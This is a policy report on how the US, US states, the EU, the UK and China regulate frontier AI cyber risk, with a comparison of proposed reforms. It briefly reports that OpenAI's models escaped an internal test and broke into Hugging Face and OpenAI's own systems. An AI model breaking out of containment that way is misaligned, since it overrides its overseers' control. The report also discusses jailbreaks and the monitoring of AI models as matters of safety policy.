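- Some outputs, such as a working exploit, might count as controlled technology. That could justify restricting those answers, but a ban on all use needs the further claim that Anthropic's filters don't work.
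- Access to the running model is the hardest case, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not go that far.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its text gave the government's position little support. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the military-intelligence rule cited in the letter covers only a defined set of countries, while the letter applied to foreigners from all countries. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

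The essay's main argument is that a customer never sees the weights or the source code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled person can take them apart to recover some of the original code. If sharing a compiled program isn't a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with Fable 5 one.

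On this reasoning, the Commerce Department could probably defend a control on the weights but would struggle to defend the blanket ban. A court may never decide the question, because the department withdrew the controls a week after the company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, which may leave the judge nothing to rule on. The department based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and the government conceded nothing about the limits of its power.

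Export controls would be an odd safeguard even if the letter was lawful, because they restrict people by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, an American criminal with a universal jailbreak could have kept using Fable 5.

### GPT-5.6 and what "voluntary" means

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

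OpenAI agreed and opened a preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of organisations included at around 20. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened.

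The company described this step as voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the limited launch as "bad news". In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official described the law correctly, since OpenAI had received no letter and the June order gave nobody the power to send one. The argument that the system is compulsory rests on incentives. By the government's account, Anthropic had lost its two best models for refusing to fix or withdraw one of them, and OpenAI would have known this when its own request arrived. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime", and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) also questions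 how voluntary the review is after the action against Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and argues that the government could use this power to favour friends and punish critics. The think tank opposes the administration, and its examples of political favouritism are hypothetical. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and its complaint about procedure doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A company the government refuses has no published criteria to meet and no appeal.

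This case shows that a government request can delay a frontier model by about two weeks, but one case can't show what would happen to a developer that refused. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, so the government was willing to ask for a delay even at a level of risk that the developer thought it could manage. For someone assessing safeguards, what CAISI learned during the delay matters more than the delay itself, but CAISI has not disclosed what it found or what would have led it to recommend a longer wait.

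### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large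 developer's annual revenue.

The duty to follow the framework can turn a company's promises into legal obligations. OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, may have broken state law if the company's framework required protections that it had not put in place. The weakness is that companies write their own frameworks. Vague promises are harder to break, so the law may encourage developers to replace specific commitments with vague ones.

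SB 53 defines catastrophic cyber risk narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also carry out the cyberattack itself, with no meaningful human oversight. In most of the misuse cases that Anthropic has published, people chose the targets or directed the work. If a gang used a model in the same way to shut down a city's water supply, the developer could argue that the attack fell outside the definition, however many people it harmed.

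The incident rule has a similar gap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July without injuring anyone. Such a break-in would be reportable only if it caused a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's threshold, or if the models used deception to get around their developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report the break-in.

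New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

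By June, Illinois legislators had passed a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold. The federal government is challenging some state rules, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law has little to do with hacking, but the lawsuit could affect how much developers spend on complying with state laws.

### The European Union

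The EU has the most demanding rules of the four jurisdictions. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers that offer such models in the EU to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models against theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but must still meet these requirements.

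The details of how to test a model for hacking are in a code of practice from July 2025, not in the Act itself. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. It defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, and counts help to human attackers as well as attacks by the model alone. Its examples include the automated discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits. A gang's use of a model to attack a city's water supply would clearly meet the European definition but might not meet the Californian one.

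Signatories to the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. This is the closest thing anywhere to a compulsory safety case. The code also generally expects independent testing, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified tester. If a model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, signatories should tell the AI Office within two days. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as OpenAI does under its framework.

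The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have it withdrawn from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and a withdrawal wouldn't remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

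These powers are four months old, and the Commission can request documents without announcing it, so outsiders may not learn of the first uses. A board or a national regulator in Europe could ask the AI Office whether it has received the report on a given model and whether it has run its own tests. If the office relies entirely on developers' reports, its legal power to test adds little protection for a European utility.

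### The UK and China

The UK has no statute on frontier models. AISI tests them by agreement with developers, and it can't demand access to a model or delay its release. This voluntary arrangement has produced better public evidence, including the Zero Energy results, than any of the laws above. It has also meant that AISI's access was short and that its report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the launch. The NCSC's advice of 1 December, the official response to the Zero Energy results, placed no new duty on developers.

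China does require a form of approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can keep the service off the market. But the assessment mostly covers the content of a model's output, particularly on politics, and the rules don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the mainland public. Moonshot's downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of AISI's attack tasks, so whatever checks the company faced in China did not make the model refuse to hack.

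China has stricter rules on reporting flaws. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products there have had to report vulnerabilities in them to the industry ministry within two days. Gold Eagle has no power to require such reports. The Chinese rule gives officials more complete information, including about unpatched flaws that the government's skilled hackers could exploit.

### Required, promised or neither

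In the table, "promised" means that a developer or government has made a public commitment but has no specific legal duty to keep it. In California, though, a promise may become enforceable if a large developer includes it in its published framework.

| Safeguard | Status | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | California; New York from January 2027 |
| Tests of hacking ability | Required | EU; California requires a summary of the developer's own risk assessment |
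| Reports of serious incidents | Required | EU and California, with different definitions; New York from January 2027 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Required | EU; California requires developers to describe their practices |
| Testing by outsiders | Promised | EU code of practice, agreements with CAISI and AISI |
| Government access before release | Promised | US framework, agreements with CAISI and AISI |
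| Classifiers, monitoring and account bans | Promised | Developers' own policies; the EU requires risk reduction but not these methods |
| Vetting of users with reduced safeguards | Promised | Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's schemes |
| A minimum resistance to jailbreaks | Neither | |
| A limit on residual cyber risk | Neither | |
| Publication of government test results | Neither | |
| A cyber safety licence before release | Neither | |

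The "neither" rows would settle whether a particular model's safeguards are enough. A developer could comply with every rule in force and still sell a model that anyone can jailbreak for $206, if it had tested the model, described the risk and judged it acceptable. The European Commission could object afterwards, but no other authority in the table has a clear power to do so on grounds of cyber risk.

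The laws also barely cover smaller attacks, which are the kind a regional water company is most likely to face. California's law covers only disasters, and the European code covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

Trusted access is another gap, and probably the easiest to overlook. The versions of these models offered to vetted users have the fewest safeguards, yet none of the rules on AI developers specifies who may use them, how quickly a stolen login must stop working or whether a foreign hospital may apply. California might not require a developer to report a stolen login, because the login doesn't give the thief the model's weights, and even the theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury.

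## Comparing proposed reforms

Politicians, campaigners and AI developers have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Three events of 2026 are useful for testing their proposals: the suspension of Fable 5, which the US government ordered without published criteria; the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models got out of an internal test; and the spread of open-weight models that can take over small networks. A reform that would have changed none of these may still be worth adopting, but its supporters should explain what it would prevent.

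### Testing or licensing before release

A US developer can decline a government test, and the government can block a model's release only by using a power meant for another purpose. A testing law would require the developer to submit the model for testing. A licensing law would also bar release until the model passed.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill close to the second kind. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account of the terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not published a text or settled who would run the tests. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also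 calls for compulsory government testing before release, but only for the models that define the frontier.

The best evidence for compulsory testing is that outsiders find weaknesses developers miss, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. A testing law could also have made OpenAI fix the configuration fault that kept AISI from checking that model's final safeguards before release. The main drawback is delay, which also affects defenders. GPT-5.6, for example, spent 13 days in limited preview.

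The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to an earlier set of OpenAI proposals because they depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet, and which it expects will take years to build. Their absence is a serious problem for licensing, because a regulator that can block a product needs to know how often its test is wrong. It matters less for a rule that only requires testing, because an imperfect test can still be informative, as AISI's Zero Energy results were despite a misconfigured router.

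More testing alone might not have prevented the Fable 5 suspension. The government had already helped attack the model's safeguards before release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic had neither a published rule about which jailbreaks justify a withdrawal nor a quick way to appeal.

A release test would also have missed the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was running the models internally. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and give too little attention to how organisations deploy and contain models.

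### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would have the government set the danger thresholds that developers now set for themselves. It lists no author, so readers can't check whose interests it serves.

Under this plan, the standards agency NIST would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, much as the United States already does for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. The levels would cover cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. One level might require any model that can cross a network like Zero Energy to run under a monitor that can halt it.

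Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. The framework compares this to the oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants.

The proposal for on-site examiners fits the Hugging Face incident best. Before OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards, an examiner could have asked how it knew that its test environment was isolated. That might not have helped, since OpenAI's staff believed it was. But outside scrutiny seems to make developers check more carefully, as Anthropic did before sharing its files with METR.

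The government would have to compete with the developers for staff, and six months is very little time. OpenAI released a Critical model without a published standard for such models. Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to see its problems the way the company does, which regulators call capture.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes starting with government examiners and letting accredited private firms assist them only once the market for such firms is robust enough to resist capture.

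The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would use private firms from the start. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each very large developer would have to hire a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted material. Developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

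A verifier that gives a company a failing result may lose that company as a client. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent. A yearly report would probably detect a loss of independence only after it had happened, so ARI's order of events seems safer.

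### What the first embedded assessors can do

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun a voluntary trial of something similar. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI admitted four organisations, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

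METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, shows how much redaction can matter, although it concerns the speed of research rather than cyber safeguards. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. METR still published its conclusion and said that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration. An outside assessor can therefore publicly contradict the company it assesses, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

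The comparison with bank examiners also makes oversight of the AI companies look stronger than it is, because METR can only describe a problem, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to fix it. A law could give official examiners the power to require changes, and it could also require that the regulator receive the unredacted findings.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

An attacker refused by one model can try a less protected one, so Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard for all frontier models. A model fails if known jailbreaks, or easily found combinations of them, can reliably make it help with cyberattacks or with weapons that could kill many people. To help models pass, they advise developers to filter requests and answers independently and to monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity.

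Developers can meet the standard, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks and the necessary methods are public. The developers of Grok and Gemini could copy these methods fairly cheaply, but their customers in security work would probably see more false alarms.

FAR.AI doesn't treat passing the standard as proof of security. The standard, like FAR.AI's tests, leaves out adaptive attacks, and a developer could train a model on the known jailbreaks without making it much safer against new ones. A regulator would therefore need a secret, regularly updated set of attacks and a precise definition of "reliably". Because FAR.AI tests models professionally, another organization should decide who passes.

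A law might also set deadlines for fixing jailbreaks according to their severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a shared rating system. It rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. This improves on Anthropic's July draft because more companies might use it, but it still needs an independent assessor.

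### Checking who the customers are

Microsoft's paper proposes expanding "know your customer" measures in AI. Banks already have to check who their customers are, and to check more thoroughly where the risk of crime is higher. Similarly, a company that hosts models might check someone renting enough hardware to run Kimi K3 around the clock much more thoroughly than someone drafting letters. Microsoft is a large host, and the paperwork would be a greater burden for its smaller competitors.

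The measure addresses a real weakness, because attackers who use an open-weight model often need to rent the machines that run it. The NCSC has linked recent attacks to cheap open models and resold access, but nobody has published a count of attackers who rent from hosts that such a law could reach. Some attackers will use hosts abroad, and others will steal an identity. Attackers who steal a legitimate company's keys would also get through, because the company would already have passed any check.

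If Anthropic had recorded its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the June order without cutting off Americans, but a hospital in France would still have lost access to the model.

### Making developers pay for harm

A developer earns money from releasing a model early, but if someone uses the model to attack a water company, the company pays for the outage. Liability would shift some of that cost to the developer. In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported on a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Representative Ro Khanna's plan combines liability with certification, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026).

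No lawsuit is yet known to have made a model harder to misuse for hacking, so the case for liability rests mostly on the incentives it would give developers. Those incentives could also lead them to block more legitimate work. The hardest question in court would be who caused the damage, because attackers combine models with ordinary tools and the victim may have left a patch uninstalled for months. A case could also take years, and the model would be obsolete by the time it ended.

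The unsigned November framework has a narrower version for military and intelligence work. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented a system's safety could face penalties for the resulting harm. This version is easier to apply because a company's own records would show what it knew.

Developers will want protection from lawsuits if they follow federal rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* opposes any such immunity. ARI has the better case while the rules are so undemanding. If Congress enacted a strict standard, it would be fairer to let courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence.

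### Rules for open weights

ARI's *After Mythos* acknowledges that rules for individual developers don't cover everything, because abilities also spread through research, open-weight releases and distillation. Testing a model achieves little if the testers can't act on the results. For example, AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but they had no power over its release.

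A mandatory delay in releasing the most dangerous weights could have changed this only if China had imposed one too. The delay would mostly hurt countries without a frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries protect themselves against losing American models by using open-weight models and negotiating guarantees of access. They note that customers in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 in June and had no contractual remedy.

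The minimum standard could also effectively ban strong open-weight models by accident. Users can strip the safeguards from any model they download, so no strong open-weight model could comply with a law that applied the standard to modified copies. If legislators want such a ban, they should vote on it openly.

### Money and tools for defenders

Better defences work against every attacker, whichever model they use. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August, asks governments to fund them, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. The letter doesn't name a sum, but it proposes sensible measures of success for the security industry: how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. A government could attach these measures to grants.

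OpenAI has committed $1 billion to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which offers subsidised access to its cyber products, training and technical support worldwide. The company announced the programme on 3 September, the day it released GPT-6 Astra. If 50,000 organisations shared the money equally, each would get $20,000 of help, which might pay for a thorough search for flaws but not for many new pump controllers.

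*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that frontier models look for flaws while experts develop the patches, with general-purpose patches published as open source. A critic quoted by CPO Magazine wants governments to pay for the basics first, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet, separating networks and keeping backups. The critic is probably right about most small utilities, because Zero Energy's defences kept out Kimi K3.1 Pro, and because someone still has to disconnect exposed controllers even if AI helps find them.

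OpenAI's October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, combines help for defenders with legal duties. It proposes that governments require developers, hosts, businesses that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI presents this partly as a lesson from the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

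Duties that cover developers' internal systems would fill a gap that release rules leave open. Many organisations would share the cost, including some that never chose to use AI but would need better security. OpenAI also has an interest in this plan, because it sells the tools that defenders would buy and because a duty spread over everyone could dilute the responsibility of the company that built the model. Legislators could accept most of the plan and still impose stricter duties on the developer than on anyone else.

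### What each proposal would have changed

The entries in this table are the author's judgements.

| Proposal | Fable 5 suspension | Hugging Face incident | Spread of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release tests with a published pass mark and appeals | Probably avoided or shortened | No change; the models were in an internal test | No change without China |
| Hazard scale and resident examiners | Probably shortened | Possibly prevented | No change |
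| Minimum safeguard standard | No change; the reported jailbreak was apparently narrow | No change; OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose | No change; users can remove safeguards |
| Customer checks by hosts | Americans could have kept access | No change | Harder for attackers who rent |
| Liability | No change | Possibly prevented, through more careful isolation | Little change; foreign developers are hard to sue |
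| Delay for open weights | No change | No change | Slower, if China took part |
| Public money for defenders | No change | Little change | Same spread, less damage |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No change | Possibly prevented | Same spread, less damage |

Addressing all three problems would require at least a release rule that allows appeals, examiners who can inspect internal tests, and money for the operators. The minimum standard would do little here because none of these events involved an ordinary criminal using a cheap universal jailbreak. It is still worth adopting because it costs little and that kind of misuse is easy to foresee.

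### The arguments against

Some people think the danger is exaggerated, as more than 80 cybersecurity executives said about Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers have a motive to advertise how frightening their products are, because they need enormous sums of money. They also observe that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". That argument is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has solved Zero Energy, but it is still a good reason to spend on basic security before anything more elaborate.

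The White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the country against China, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the administration's private letter to Anthropic was harder for a company to plan for than most of the proposed rules would be.

Others worry that rules will entrench a few large firms, as Stan argued about the secret White House framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating. Rules limited to the strongest models, as Microsoft and the Senate negotiators propose, would spare most small companies, but a start-up that built such a model would still face costs that OpenAI can easily afford.

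Rules can also slow defenders, as David Sacks argued when he objected to blocking bug fixes that Chinese models perform freely. This is a good argument against crude blocking, which most of these proposals don't require. Examiners could even make it easier to relax a classifier by confirming that the remaining safeguards hold.

Senator Bernie Sanders has planned legislation for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, Gold reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now accept limits too, though they want development to continue. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, they propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

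A week earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) described limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such limits might restrain hacking ability more than one would expect, since much of that ability seems to come from general skill. But better tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

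A pause would give the water company more time to repair its network before a stronger model arrived. It wouldn't remove Kimi K3.1 Pro from anyone's computer, and it wouldn't last long without China's agreement.

### What the next Congress can do

Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new one convenes on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and similar bills will have to reintroduce them.

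Democrats will control both houses, so their committees can demand evidence without passing a law. They could subpoena the unpublished White House framework and CAISI's test results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The administration might resist, and some material is classified, but legislators would learn something even from a closed briefing.

A new law is harder to achieve because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so at least some Republicans have to agree. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee in the previous Congress, has published six principles. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a guide to both legislation and executive action. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises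 the government's proposed role in testing.

The biggest dispute may be over state law, which the September Senate draft would override. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and FAR.AI, wrote to the Senate on 16 September asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Londono wants a single federal law to replace the state rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called an earlier proposal to block state AI regulation for ten years "too blunt".

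A deal is possible on cybersecurity in particular. ARI's own paper treats cybersecurity as one of the few areas where federal rules could displace state ones, provided Congress first enacts a strong framework.

An adviser should read closely how any such deal defines the threats it covers. Cruz said his talks with Thune and Klobuchar were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A bill written for those threats could leave out a cyberattack that shuts down a regional water supply for a week.

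CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. If Congress follows the same pattern, it is more likely to require testing and incident reports than a licence. Amending the June order would be a smaller change and wouldn't need Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a proposal to add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

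New York's law takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets. A federal statute that overrides state rules could cancel it within its first year.
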